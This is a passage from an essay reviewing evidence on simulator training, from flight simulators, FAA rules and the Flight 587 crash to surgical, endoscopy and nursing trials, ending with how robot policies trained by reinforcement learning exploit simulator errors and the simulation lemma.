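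The instructors who recorded the attempts knew which course each student was on. The researchers also filled in nearly 10% of the data with group averages, which makes each group look more uniform than it was and the differences between groups more certain. These problems probably don't explain a drop from 21 attempted landings to 5, but they make the smaller differences less reliable.

Students in the device group had about 28 hours in the aircraft out of nearly 70 hours of training. Callender puts the ordinary US minimum for a private license at 40 flight hours, and the average that applicants actually have at up to 75. So simulators can apparently replace a good part of a beginner's live training. But the study ended when the students got their licenses, so it didn't measure how safely they flew afterward.

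### Whether the simulator has to move

An airline simulator stands on mechanical legs that tilt and shake the cabin. It costs millions of dollars, compared with several thousand for a trainer that runs on a personal computer, so researchers have tried to find out whether the motion helps.

The evidence that simulator motion improves pilot training is weak. Vaden and Hall (2005) pooled seven studies and found a statistically insignificant advantage of 0.16 standard deviations for training with motion. If the effect is real, the average pilot trained with motion would outperform about 56% of those trained without it, instead of 50%. De Winter, Dodou and Mulder (2012) analyzed 24 comparisons from experiments between 1963 and 2011 and, according to AVweb's *Simulator Training*, found no evidence that motion improves flying in real aircraft. Motion did seem to matter for beginners learning to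 handle disturbances such as wind shear or to control unstable vehicles, but not for experts practicing ordinary airplane maneuvers.

In one experiment from the 1970s, the simulator sometimes randomly banked in the wrong direction. None of the participants noticed, even when the researchers asked about it.

Seven studies are too few to rule out a useful benefit. AVweb also points out that modern airliners mostly fly on autopilot, so even an experienced pilot may be close to a beginner at flying by hand through a disturbance.

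### How training moved out of the aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US flying, let simulators replace aircraft in stages. The FAA's *Advanced Simulation* (1980), the rule that completed most of the change, recounts the earlier stages. From 1954, airline pilots could do all but four maneuvers of their regular proficiency check in a simulator. In the late 1960s, simulators began to show the view out of the window, which pilots need for practicing landings and engine failures on takeoff. By the end of 1973, training for the airline transport pilot certificate, the highest US license, required only about an hour and a half in the aircraft.

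Safety was one reason airlines moved training from aircraft to simulators. US airlines had 67 accidents on training flights between 1962 and 1980, six of them fatal. In 1979 the airlines logged about 39,000 hours of training flights in large jets. If that was a typical year, they had roughly one accident per 10,000 hours. The real rate was probably lower, because airlines did more of their training in aircraft before 1973.

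Simulators also let pilots practice things that no instructor would try in an airliner, such as a burst tire on landing. The FAA thought this was important because most airline accidents happened when crews failed to deal with an abnormal situation, not because they couldn't fly a particular maneuver. Training in real airliners was also expensive. A Boeing 747 burned more than 3,200 gallons of fuel an hour, and the FAA expected full use of simulators to save airlines over $90 million a year.

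The 1980 rule defined three levels of simulator and allowed more training in the better ones. At the second level, the controls had to feel like the aircraft's, and the cabin had to start moving no more than 150 milliseconds later than the aircraft would. The FAA refused to accept better pictures in place of motion, because pictures can't convey the first jolt of a movement. The third level added daylight scenes and the shaking of a stall, and allowed nearly all training and testing to take place on the ground. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) reported that simulators could provide up to 100% of the training, testing and checking the FAA required, and that most major airlines did most or all of theirs in simulators.

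Even with "100%" simulator training, becoming an airline pilot still required flying. Pilots who used the second level of simulator had already flown a good deal. To move to another airliner of the same group, a pilot had to be already qualified as at least a copilot in that group. A copilot could train in the simulator to become captain of a familiar type after 500 hours as a copilot in the group. For an unfamiliar type, the requirement was 2,500 hours and experience on at least two others. The FAA expected less experienced pilots to use the third level, but an airline transport pilot certificate still required 1,500 hours of flight time.

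Pilots also continued training in real aircraft after the simulator. A new captain made their first airline flights under a company check pilot, who remained legally in command. Airlines that wanted to use older simulators while they upgraded had to give captains at least 25 hours of this supervised flying, with five landings, and copilots at least 15 hours, with three landings. Even with the best simulators, pilots had to do their supervised airline flights in the aircraft, and captains had to take a later check on an airline route in the aircraft too.

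So the rule removed one stage of live training, which came after long experience on other aircraft and before supervised flights on the new one. The FAA's direct evidence that this was safe came mainly from two operational studies, in which pilots met the existing requirements in less advanced simulators. One critic complained that the agency had not shown that safety would be maintained. The FAA replied that the critic had no data either, and that NASA had landed men on the Moon in a craft they had never flown before. But those astronauts were experienced jet pilots, and the mission commanders had also practiced in a jet-powered flying trainer, from which Neil Armstrong had to eject in 1968.

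Another critic argued that pilots become complacent in a simulator because it cannot crash. The FAA answered that the simulator stages a dramatic crash, and that a pilot who fails in front of colleagues and an employer may feel more pressure than in the air. The claim about pressure is plausible for a proficiency test with a job at stake, but the FAA offered no measurements to support it.

Airline accident rates have fallen a great deal since 1980, so the move to simulator training is unlikely to have done serious harm. But engines, warning systems and air traffic control also improved over those years, so the overall record can't show how much of the decline, if any, came from simulators.

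### American Airlines Flight 587

A simulator can also teach pilots something false. On November 12, 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 took off from New York for Santo Domingo, about 100 seconds behind a Boeing 747. The first officer, or copilot, was flying the aircraft, an Airbus A300-600. Large aircraft leave swirling air, called wake turbulence, behind them, and the Airbus flew into the 747's wake twice. The first encounter was mild. The second came 15 seconds later, when the Airbus was turning and already banked 23 degrees to the left. The second encounter alone would have rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees further.

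The first officer turned the control wheel sharply to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal to its limit. The rudder is the hinged part of the upright tail fin, and it swings the nose left or right. He then pushed the pedals back and forth to their limits. Each reversal increased the plane's sideways motion, until the force on the fin was about twice the maximum its designers expected in service. The fin broke off less than seven seconds after the first push. All 260 people aboard and five people on the ground died.

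The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found nothing wrong with the fin, which had withstood well over the load the rules required. Much of the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) therefore concerns why the first officer used the rudder as he did. One possible reason was a simulator exercise American used to teach pilots to recover from extreme angles. The first officer had done this training four times between 1997 and 2000.

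In the exercise, an instructor told the pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet, and some instructors said it was a 747. The simulator rolled about 10 degrees one way and then beyond 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled that far, American's program switched off the effect of the wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. The pilots did not know this, and the instructors told them to react quickly.

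Real wakes do much less to an aircraft of that size. Pilots of large airliners who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated the bank at 30 degrees or less, and never at more than 60. In a real aircraft, the controls also work from the start. The NTSB had six pilots try the exercise with four combinations of wheel and rudder, from gentle to extreme, and the average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every combination. Someone who trained on this exercise could easily conclude that a wake is a deadly threat and that large control movements do little at first.

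Large rudder movements have a powerful effect at 250 knots. The A300-600 also had the lightest pedals of any airliner the NTSB compared, and the same pedal movement had twice as much effect at 250 knots as at 165. The simulator's pedals were inaccurate too, moving further under a hard push than the real ones did.

The NTSB concluded that the simulator exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of wake turbulence and taught him responses that would have surprising effects in a real aircraft. It found that the fin separated probably because of his "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed the design of the rudder system and parts of American Airlines' training program as contributing factors.

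The simulator could have taught the first officer to overuse the rudder, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. A captain who flew with him in 1997 saw him respond to a mild wake with rapid, full swings of the rudder. When the captain questioned this, the first officer said the training program had told him to do it, which suggests that he had drawn the wrong lesson from it. But many other pilots took the same program, and this captain had never seen anyone else react that way. American did not teach pilots to swing the rudder back and forth, and one of its training videos warned them against jamming in full rudder. The classroom part of the program did recommend some rudder to help with rolling, so the simulator was not the only possible source of the habit.

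Live flying did not correct his habit. Airline pilots rarely use much rudder at high speed, so routine flights had given him little chance to learn what it does. A false lesson from a simulator can last for years when live training leaves out the situation it applies to.

Several experts had foreseen the problem. In 1997, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote to colleagues that training simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles", when the aircraft is flying partly sideways. That May, one of American's flight managers warned in a memo that high-angle training in its simulators would probably give pilots false confidence. When manufacturers and the FAA made similar criticisms, the airline's chief pilot replied that American did not teach pilots to use rudder first or on its own.

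After the crash, American stopped presenting the exercise as a takeoff behind a heavy jet. Its instructors now put the simulator at an extreme angle, freeze it while they discuss the situation, and then let the pilot recover. The investigators also suggested that a simple computer display might sometimes be better than a full simulator for this kind of training, because pilots are less likely to learn something false from it.

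### Practicing a stall

American left full stalls out of the same program because its simulators couldn't reproduce them. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Manufacturers measure how an airliner behaves as it approaches a stall, but they have few measurements from deep in one, where test flights are dangerous and the aircraft may roll either way. Airlines therefore taught pilots to recover at the first warning, and manufacturers advised ending simulator exercises there.

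In February 2009, when a stall warning sounded on Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, the captain pulled back on the controls instead of correctly pushing forward. Fifty people died in the crash. In 2013, the FAA gave airlines until 2019 to start training pilots in full stalls, and in 2016 it issued standards for the simulators used for this training.

Under these standards, a simulator has to imitate the aircraft up to 10 degrees beyond the angle at which the wing stalls. Where flight-test data run out, engineers may use wind-tunnel results and calculations. A pilot who knows how that aircraft or a similar one stalls must then judge whether the simulator behaves believably. The instructor must also have a display that shows when the simulator has gone beyond the range in which its behavior is well supported, a warning that nobody had in Flight 587's training exercise.

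Pilots need the new simulators to teach them to recognize a stall and push the nose down. This is the right response whichever way the aircraft rolls, so a simulator can teach it without predicting exactly how a particular airliner will roll or fall. But a test pilot's opinion that a simulated stall feels right doesn't measure whether the training transfers to real aircraft, and nobody will stall airliners carrying passengers to measure this.

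### The 1,500-hour rule

The Colgan crash also led Congress to require more live flying. Since 2013, a new copilot at a US passenger airline has needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours. Before that, 250 hours could be enough. Military pilots can now qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved university courses with 1,000 or 1,250. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours when they crashed.

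The *Pilot Source Study* (2010) compared the training records of new pilots at US regional airlines and found that the best performers included those who had arrived with 500 to 1,000 hours. It did not find that pilots with more live hours did better, as we would expect if live hours mattered most. The pilots with 500 to 1,000 hours were not a random sample, though. Many came straight from university aviation programs, and an airline would probably hire someone with so few hours only if they looked promising. The study also measured success in training, not how safely people flew afterward.

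Accident figures don't settle the question either. For almost 16 years after the Colgan crash, no US passenger airline had an accident nearly as deadly, until a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. Supporters of the rule cite those years as evidence that it works, but European airlines hire copilots with around 200 hours and also have a very good safety record. The 2013 rule also introduced a course with 10 simulator hours for new candidates, so any improvement in the United States could have come from better simulator training instead of more flying.

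The value of flight hours also depends on what pilots do in them. Many American pilots reach 1,500 hours by teaching beginners in small propeller aircraft, mostly in good weather. This teaches them judgment and how to talk to air traffic control. But it is rather poor practice for flying an airliner, and an hour in a good airliner simulator may be closer to the job. In 2023, Congress discussed counting more simulator time toward the total, but the aviation law it passed in 2024 kept the 1,500-hour requirement.

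### The multi-crew license

The multi-crew pilot license, which the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced in 2006, trains people from early on to work as airline copilots. Trainees need at least 240 hours of training, but most of it can be in simulators, and many courses include fewer than 100 hours in real aircraft. Trainees normally make 12 takeoffs and landings in a real airliner, then fly with passengers under supervision. The license lets them work as a copilot in an airline crew, but it doesn't by itself let them fly a small aircraft alone. The United States does not issue it.

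This is the nearest thing in aviation to replacing live training for beginners, and airlines in Europe and Asia have hired pilots this way for years. Accidents have not obviously risen, but that is a weak test of the training. Airlines usually choose these trainees carefully, so a high pass rate may reflect how they were selected. A fair test would be a non-inferiority trial that randomly assigned similar applicants to the two kinds of course and compared their flying a year or two later. Even that would mostly measure how well the new pilots perform beside an experienced captain, who can take over if they make a mistake.

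## Surgeons and other clinicians trained in simulators

To judge what simulators could prevent in surgery, we first need to know how much harm surgeons do while they learn.

### The first operations

Around 1990, American surgeons began removing the gallbladder through a few small holes instead of opening the abdomen, using long instruments and a camera that showed the operation on a screen. Most had done the open operation many times, but the keyhole version looks and feels quite different, and many surgeons took only a short course before trying it on patients. They most feared cutting the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, after mistaking it for the small duct that drains the gallbladder. Repairing the main duct takes major surgery.

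The Southern Surgeons Club, a group that pooled its members' results, reported seven bile duct injuries in *A Prospective Analysis of 1518 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies* (1991). The injury rate was 2.2% among the first 13 patients of each surgical group and 0.1% among later patients. In *The Learning Curve for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Moore and Bennett (1995) followed 55 of the club's surgeons through 8,839 operations. About 90% of the 15 injuries happened within a surgeon's first 30 cases. Using a statistical model, Moore and Bennett estimated that the risk fell from 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation to 0.17% in the fiftieth.

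By that estimate, 1,000 first operations would injure about 17 patients, about 15 more than 1,000 fiftieth operations would. But the operation was new to everyone, so these surgeons had nobody much more experienced to help them. Residents, doctors training in a specialty, now learn it beside someone who has done it hundreds of times, so the harm today is probably smaller.

In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way and colleagues (2003) analyzed 252 injuries and attributed 97% mainly to surgeons misreading what they saw on the screen. Only 3% came from faults of technical skill, so better hand skills would not have prevented most of the injuries. A simulator that teaches steady use of the instruments may make a trainee much faster and neater but leave this risk about the same.

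### Simulators added to normal training

*Virtual reality training improves operating room performance* (Seymour et al., 2002) describes an early trial on gallbladder removal. Eight surgical residents practiced on a simulator until they matched the scores of experienced surgeons, and eight others did not use it. The simulator showed simple geometric shapes instead of organs, and the residents practiced touching targets with an instrument that burns tissue. Each of the 16 then dissected a real gallbladder under a surgeon's supervision. Two investigators checked each minute of video from the operations for eight kinds of error. Neither the surgeon nor the investigators knew which residents had trained on the simulator.

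The simulator-trained residents made an average of 1.19 errors per case, against 7.38 for the others, and finished the dissection 29% faster. Residents without simulator training were five times as likely to injure the gallbladder or burn the wrong tissue. The effect is very large for such a crude-looking simulator, but the study included only 16 residents, and most of the errors would have done the patient no lasting harm.

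*Transferability of Simulation-Based Training in Laparoscopic Surgeries* (Spiliotis, Spiliotis and Palios, 2020) reviewed this trial and 17 other randomized trials of keyhole surgery. It concludes that simulation leads to better performance than conventional training. But most of the trials tested simulation only as a supplement to conventional training, which the residents in the simulator groups continued.

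Two trials in the review indicate roughly how long the advantage lasts. Palter and colleagues had 20 residents each perform five gallbladder removals, and half of the residents first took a course that included simulators. The course group did better in the first four operations but not in the fifth, so the others seem to have caught up after practicing on four patients. In Orzech and colleagues' trial of keyhole stitching, residents without simulator training needed six attempts on patients to reach an acceptable result. Even an advantage that lasts only a few operations matters if, as the bile duct figures suggest, a surgeon's first few patients run the greatest risk.

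Simulator training can also improve performance in the simulator without improving it in real operations. Nilsson and colleagues trained beginners to handle the camera during keyhole surgery. The trained groups did better than untrained beginners on a simulated test, but not in the operating room.

### Hernias and kidney stones

Unlike most studies, a trial of keyhole hernia repair by Zendejas and colleagues (2011) followed the patients after surgery. Of the fifty residents who took part, one group took an online course and a written test, then practiced on a box trainer, a box with holes for real instruments, until they could complete the task in under two minutes twice in a row. The other group had only the standard training. *The impact of surgical simulation on patient outcomes* (Meling and Meling, 2020) reports that the box-trained residents operated faster and made fewer errors. Their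 patients also had fewer complications, such as bleeding under the skin, wound infection and difficulty passing urine, and fewer of them had to stay overnight. Three months later, the two groups of patients had similar rates of groin pain and returning hernias.

*Effect of Simulation-based Training on Surgical Proficiency and Patient Outcomes* (Aydın, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger trial, SIMULATE. It tested simulator training for an operation in which a urologist passes a thin telescope through the bladder and up the ureter, the tube from the kidney, usually to treat a stone. The researchers recruited 94 residents who had done the operation no more than ten times, and randomly chose some of them to receive simulator training on top of their normal training. They followed each resident for 25 operations or 18 months.

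The trial mainly measured how soon residents became proficient, defined as scoring at least 28 on a standard rating scale in three consecutive operations. In the simulator group, 21 residents reached this standard after a median of eight operations, compared with 18 in the other group after a median of nine. Simulator-trained residents reached it at about 1.4 times the rate of the others, but the confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 2.75, so the trial doesn't show that simulation made residents proficient any sooner.

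The complication results look better for simulation, with 15 in the simulator group and 37 in the other. If each group did about half of the 1,140 operations, those are rates of roughly 2.6% and 6.5%. The simulator group had 3 ureter injuries and the other group had 9. Aydın and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such a gap, but that seems inconsistent with the counts. If the groups did equal numbers of operations, chance would split 12 injuries at least this unevenly about one time in seven. The gap in total complications is much harder to explain by chance.

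Another weakness is that 29 of the 94 recruits contributed no operations, so the remaining residents may no longer have been comparable. The complications were also a secondary measure. Even so, SIMULATE gives a useful estimate of the harm to patients when residents learn by operating on them under modern supervision. Again assuming equal numbers, residents with conventional training injured a ureter about once in every 63 operations. Experienced urologists injure ureters too, so only some of these injuries are due to inexperience.

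### How few trials follow the patients

Meling and Meling searched for randomized trials that tested surgical simulation on real patients and found 19, with a median of 22 operators. Simulation improved some measure of performance in 13 of them. Only four recorded what happened to patients afterward, and Zendejas's trial was the only one in which patients did significantly better.

In one of the other three, surgical residents learned to widen narrowed arteries, and in another, hospital doctors learned to place a tube in a large neck vein. In the third, expert surgeons rehearsed the repair of a swollen aorta on a simulation of the patient's own anatomy. None of the three was likely to detect a change in complications. If 5% of patients had a complication and simulation cut this to 2.5%, a trial would need about 900 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.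 It would need far more for bile duct injuries, which are many times rarer.

These trials mostly show that simulator-trained doctors do better on rating scales, which are easier to collect than data on complications. They don't show that simulation fails to protect patients. In the seven trials that Meling and Meling could combine in their review, ratings improved by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ), enough to move an average resident up to about the 69th percentile. Meling and Meling also report that simulator-trained doctors were 44% faster, but they misstate a difference of 0.44 standard deviations as a percentage. That figure also leaves out one trial with unusual results. With that trial included, the difference was 0.23 standard deviations and not significant.

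### Sixteen hours on a simulator or on patients

In all of these trials, simulation supplemented other training, but Haycock and colleagues (2010) tested it as a replacement for training on patients at four hospitals in London, Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Rome. They randomly assigned 40 doctors and nurses who had never performed a colonoscopy to 16 hours of training on either a simulator or patients. Of the 40, 36 finished.

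The simulator group followed a set program that went step by step from the rectum to the cecum, with little help from trainers. The patient group had four half-day sessions of one-to-one teaching from an expert, and each trainee performed at least eight colonoscopies. Everyone did three simulated cases before and after the training.

Then each trainee examined three real patients. An expert who didn't know how the trainee had trained watched in silence, ready to take over if the patient was at risk. Trainees had 20 minutes to reach the cecum. The researchers chose fairly easy cases, excluding patients over 75 and anyone with a history of bowel surgery or difficult colonoscopy.

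| After training | Simulator group | Patient group |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases in which the trainee reached the cecum | 95% | 70% |
| Median time on simulated cases | 407 seconds | 743 seconds |
| Real patients in whom the trainee reached the cecum | 11% (6 of 54) | 7% (4 of 54) |
| Median overall score with real patients | 16 | 17 |
| Median score on the British assessment form, real patients | 16 | 18 |

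The simulator group did far better on the simulator, but the groups did not differ significantly with real patients. The simulator group may have started at a disadvantage. Before training, it had reached the cecum in 26% of simulated cases, compared with 56% for the patient group, which also included more doctors specializing in the digestive system. The only trainee whom an assessor stopped for good over safety concerns had trained on the simulator, but one case is too few to draw conclusions about risk.

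Haycock, in *Quality assurance of training in diagnostic and therapeutic gastrointestinal endoscopy*, calls the two kinds of training equivalent, but the trial can't support that claim because it was too small and the test was too hard. The thesis's sponsors included Olympus Keymed, which makes the simulator.

### What 36 trainees can rule out

The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of five points on the overall score, which they expected to be about one standard deviation. With 16 trainees in each group, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference that big. This is a very large difference, which would put the average simulator trainee below 84% of those who had learned on patients. If the true difference were half as large, which would still matter to patients, they would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

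With 18 trainees in each group and a standard deviation of five points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 points either side of the observed difference. If the averages differed by one point, as the medians did, the simulator group could have been from about 4.4 points worse to 2.4 points better. That range narrowly rules out a difference of a full standard deviation.

The interval for the share of patients in whom trainees reached the cecum runs from about 7 percentage points worse to 15 points better. It should be wider, because each trainee examined three patients and the calculation treats them as if a different person had examined each one.

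A trial needs four times as many trainees to detect a difference half as large. To show that simulator training falls short by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation, Haycock and colleagues would have needed about 16 times as many, or some 250 in each group, which is more new endoscopists than most countries train in a year.

The second problem, which more trainees would not have fixed, is that both groups were still near-beginners. Trainees in both groups failed to reach the cecum in about nine patients out of ten. The Beijing trainees described earlier needed dozens of cases to reach it reliably, so eight colonoscopies had probably taught the patient group little. Two groups of near-beginners will get similar scores however they trained. Haycock and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring forms, which were designed to assess whether someone is competent, may not distinguish one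 beginner from another.

They also consider whether the simulator group had learned to "play the game", using tricks that work only on the simulator. They reject this because the group should then have done worse with patients than trainees who had learned on patients. But those trainees succeeded only 7% of the time, so the simulator group could not have done much worse.

At the very start of training, 16 hours on a simulator with little teaching seem to be about as effective as 16 hours with patients and an expert. If so, hospitals could spare patients a beginner's first eight attempts and save the expert's time. The simulator would replace practice on patients only for the first small part of a long training.

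Franzeck and colleagues found something similar with 24 medical students who learned to handle the camera in keyhole surgery. Some practiced on simulators and others in the operating room, and both groups improved. Spiliotis and colleagues report that the simulator group did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Holding the camera is a simple skill that an assistant learns early.

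### A ratio of 0.45

Haycock's result is hard to reconcile with the September 2025 Cochrane update, in which simulator trainees completed procedures unaided at 0.45 times the rate of novices taught on patients (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.74, from 174 procedures in two trials). If patient-trained novices complete 72 of every 100 procedures unaided, simulator trainees would complete about 32, with an interval from 19 to 53. If patient-trained novices complete only 7 in 100, as in Haycock's trial, simulator trainees would complete about 3, but Haycock's simulator group completed 11.

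*A Prospective Randomized Trial Comparing a Virtual Reality Simulator to Bedside Teaching* (Gerson and Van Dam, 2003) describes a sigmoidoscopy trial in which residents taught at the bedside had a success rate of 72%, compared with 29% for those trained on a simulator. Sixteen residents took part, and each examined about four patients. The simulator group had particular trouble inserting the tube and getting it past the first sharp bend. They also succeeded less often in turning the tip back to inspect the rectum (56% against 84%). Patients reported about the same discomfort with both groups.

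Gerson and Van Dam's test was better at telling the groups apart, because sigmoidoscopy is easy enough for some beginners to learn quickly. According to *Validation of a Tool-Based Visual Anorectal Examination Advanced Simulator*, the simulator group had two weeks' access to a machine with six sample cases, while the bedside group examined ten patients with a specialist who corrected them. Some of the gap may be due to the specialist's teaching rather than to practice on patients. The simulator was also older than Haycock's, and the assessors knew how each resident had trained.

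Cochrane appears to have combined these two trials, because Gerson and Van Dam's 66 procedures and the 108 in Haycock's table add up to 174. The combined ratio is puzzling, since Haycock's result slightly favored the simulator. Combining the published figures in the usual way gives 0.45, with the same confidence interval as Cochrane's (0.27 to 0.74), only if Haycock's two groups are swapped. Cochrane may have swapped them by mistake. With the groups as Haycock and colleagues reported them, the ratio is about 0.5 if both trials measure the same effect. The usual method for trials that disagree gives about 0.7, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.4, which includes no difference.

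The 2018 edition, *Virtual reality simulation training for health professions trainees in gastrointestinal endoscopy*, already gave the same ratio, so the update added no new trials to this comparison. The two trials are safer to consider separately, because one found that bedside teaching was much better for an easy procedure and the other found little difference at the start of a hard one. Cochrane rates the combined evidence as low-certainty and doesn't advise for or against replacing early training on patients with simulators. It finds that combining simulator and patient training seems to work better than using the simulator alone.

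### Why a newer review is more favorable

The favorable review by Gadour and colleagues appeared in March 2026, six months after Cochrane's. It covers 30 studies and 901 clinicians, while Cochrane's covers 20 trials and 500 participants. The two reviews differ mostly because they included different kinds of evidence, so the larger one isn't necessarily the better guide.

Cochrane accepted only trials that assigned trainees to groups at random, or nearly so, and tested them on patients. Gadour and colleagues also accepted studies that tested one group before and after simulator practice. Nearly everyone improves with practice, so such a study can't show whether training on patients would have worked better. Several other studies in their review compared experts with novices on a simulator for a procedure on the bile ducts. Experts did better, which suggests that the simulator measures something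 related to skill but doesn't show that anyone learned that skill from it. Gadour and colleagues rated ten of the 30 studies at high risk of bias because they weren't randomized, and only four at low risk.

Their review reports an odds ratio of 65.7 for completing an examination of the upper gut unaided, from a trial by Di Giulio and colleagues with 22 trainees. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) *The Effect of Virtual Endoscopy Simulator Training on Novices* (Qiao, Bai and colleagues, 2014) gives what seem to be the same trial's results as percentages. Simulator-trained doctors completed 87.7% of examinations unaided, against 70.0% for the others, which is an odds ratio of about 3. They needed help in 41% of cases, against 98% for the others, which is an odds ratio of about 70. The 65.7 therefore probably describes how often trainees needed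 help, not how often they finished.

Gadour and colleagues also cite the earlier review's result for colonoscopy, where trainees with simulator training completed 89.3% of procedures unaided, compared with 88.9% for those without it. Qiao and colleagues got these figures by combining seven trials whose control groups had bedside teaching, lectures or videos. The trials' results varied far more than chance would explain, and the comparisons were so different that their average is weak evidence on whether simulators can replace patients.

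### Half of a student nurse's clinical hours

The largest health care trial of replacing clinical practice with simulation involved student nurses, who spend many hours of their degree on hospital wards and in clinics. Hayden and colleagues (2014) ran the trial, *The NCSBN National Simulation Study*, at ten American nursing schools for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which represents the regulators who license nurses. From 2011, the researchers randomly assigned new students to one of three programs. The first replaced no more than 10% of clinical hours with simulation, as schools commonly did already. The others replaced 25% and 50%. In the simulations, students cared for computer-controlled mannequins or actors playing patients, then discussed with an instructor what they had done.

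The 666 students who completed the study graduated in 2013. The groups did not differ significantly in nursing knowledge, instructors' ratings of clinical skill or pass rates in the national licensing exam. The researchers then followed graduates into their first jobs, where managers rated them after six weeks, three months and six months. Again, the groups did not differ significantly.

This trial was much more likely than Haycock's to detect a difference. With about 220 students in each group and about 87% passing the exam, the confidence interval for the difference in pass rates extends about 6 percentage points either way. The trial would almost certainly have detected a gap of 10 points, but it might have missed a gap of 3 or 4.

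Neither the exam nor a manager's rating directly measures harm to patients. The exam tests knowledge and judgment with questions on a computer, and an overall rating may miss a rare but dangerous mistake. The schools also ran the simulations with unusual care, using trained instructors and a standard method of discussion afterward. A school that buys mannequins and cuts ward hours without these may not get the same result.

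Even with those reservations, this is the best evidence that simulation can replace part of live clinical training. It may have worked partly because ward time is an inefficient way to learn. A student nurse on a ward may watch, wait or repeat a familiar task for much of a shift, and may never see a patient whose condition suddenly gets worse. In a simulation, every student can take charge of such a patient's care. The trial doesn't show that schools could replace the other half of the hours. The first hours that simulation replaces are probably the easiest to do without, as with the falling transfer effectiveness ratio in pilot training.

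### Training to a standard

Haycock's trainees stopped after 16 hours whether or not they had learned the task, while Seymour's and Zendejas's trained until they were good enough. Teachers call the second approach proficiency-based training or mastery learning. *Simulation in endoscopy* (Khan, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2019) recommends it as one of four best practices for teaching with simulators.

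Experienced clinicians first perform the task on the simulator, and their scores become the target. Trainees then practice until they reach that target, usually at least twice in a row so that one lucky attempt isn't enough. They move on to patients only after that.

Training to a set standard, rather than for a set time, helps because people learn at very different speeds. Suppose three residents need 6, 9 and 15 hours to learn to tie a knot in keyhole surgery. A ten-hour course wastes four hours of the first resident's time and sends the third to the operating room unready. A course with a standard takes the same 30 hours in total, but no one finishes before they are ready. The group's average skill may improve only a little. The larger benefit is the improvement in the weakest trainees, who are the most likely to injure someone.

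A trial by Ahlberg and colleagues, which Spiliotis and colleagues include in their review, fits this account. Residents who had trained to a standard made fewer errors in their first ten gallbladder removals than untrained residents, and their performance was more uniform. But the trial had only 13 residents, so one or two unusually clumsy ones could have produced much of the wide variation among the untrained group.

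There is less evidence that the standard itself is responsible. Residents who trained to a standard usually had more practice than the comparison group, which would help with or without a standard. Hashimoto and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between trainees who repeated each endoscopy task ten times and trainees who continued until they met a benchmark twice in a row. Everyone in the benchmark group passed a skills exam, compared with 88.9% of the fixed-repetition group. However, one failure in a group of nine would produce that percentage, and trainees take the practical part of the exam on a simulator rather than on patients.

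A standard also has to measure the right thing. Before Haycock's trial, 23 experts, who had each done at least 1,000 colonoscopies, and 26 novices tried the same model of simulator. The experts reached the cecum in a median of 220 seconds, against 780 for the novices, so a time limit would have separated them well. But the experts did worse on the simulator's score for the virtual patient's pain, probably because they were willing to push harder to get past a difficult loop. A standard based on that score would have passed more of the novices than of the experts.

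## Robots and vehicles trained in simulation

The trainees in Haycock's trial had 16 hours on their simulator, which is little time to discover its flaws. But a robot's policy can make millions of attempts in simulation, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the score. If exploiting a flaw in the simulator raises the score, the policy will probably learn to do it.

### How a policy exploits its simulator

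Physics simulators often handle a collision by letting two bodies overlap slightly and then pushing them apart. Suppose this push is a little too strong on the delivery robot's simulated staircase. While exploring, the robot will eventually jam a foot into the edge of a step, and the simulator will throw it forward. This gets the parcel down faster, so training makes the robot do it more often. On a real staircase, the same move would trip it. A person would notice that something was wrong with the simulated stairs, but the policy has been trained only on those stairs.

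Small, ordinary simulator errors also distort training. If 1,000 strides are equally good in reality, and a simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, typically about one point, the stride with the highest simulated score will look about three points better than it is, mainly because of a lucky error. RL searches through far more than 1,000 candidates, so a policy's score in the simulator where it trained is nearly always too high. With enough extra training, the score can keep rising while real performance gets worse.

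### The simulation lemma

A result called the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a simulator can misjudge a policy. Call the policy's value V in reality and V̂ in the simulator. Value here means the average total of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

|V − V̂| ≤ εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γεₜ/(2(1 − γ)²)

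Here εᵣ is the simulator's largest error about rewards, and εₜ is its largest error about what happens next. The second error is measured by the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. If the simulated chance of a slip is 1% and the real chance is 1.5%, the probabilities of slipping and of not slipping are each off by half a percentage point, so the distance is 0.01.

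Now let γ be 0.99, so that a policy's total reward can be at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With exact rewards and a next-state error of 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.01²) = 49.5. An error of half a percentage point per step could apparently reduce the total reward by about half of the maximum.

Part of that comes from looseness in the usual proof. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that this proof adds a new error at every step, even after the simulated and real robots have diverged. Lobel and Parr account for the fact that the two can diverge only once, and get an exact worst case of 33.1.

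The worst-case example has only two states. In the simulator, the robot earns 1 point at every step forever. In reality, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state that it can never leave and where it earns nothing. The loss can be this large only if every simulator error is in the same direction, loses as many points as possible and is permanent.

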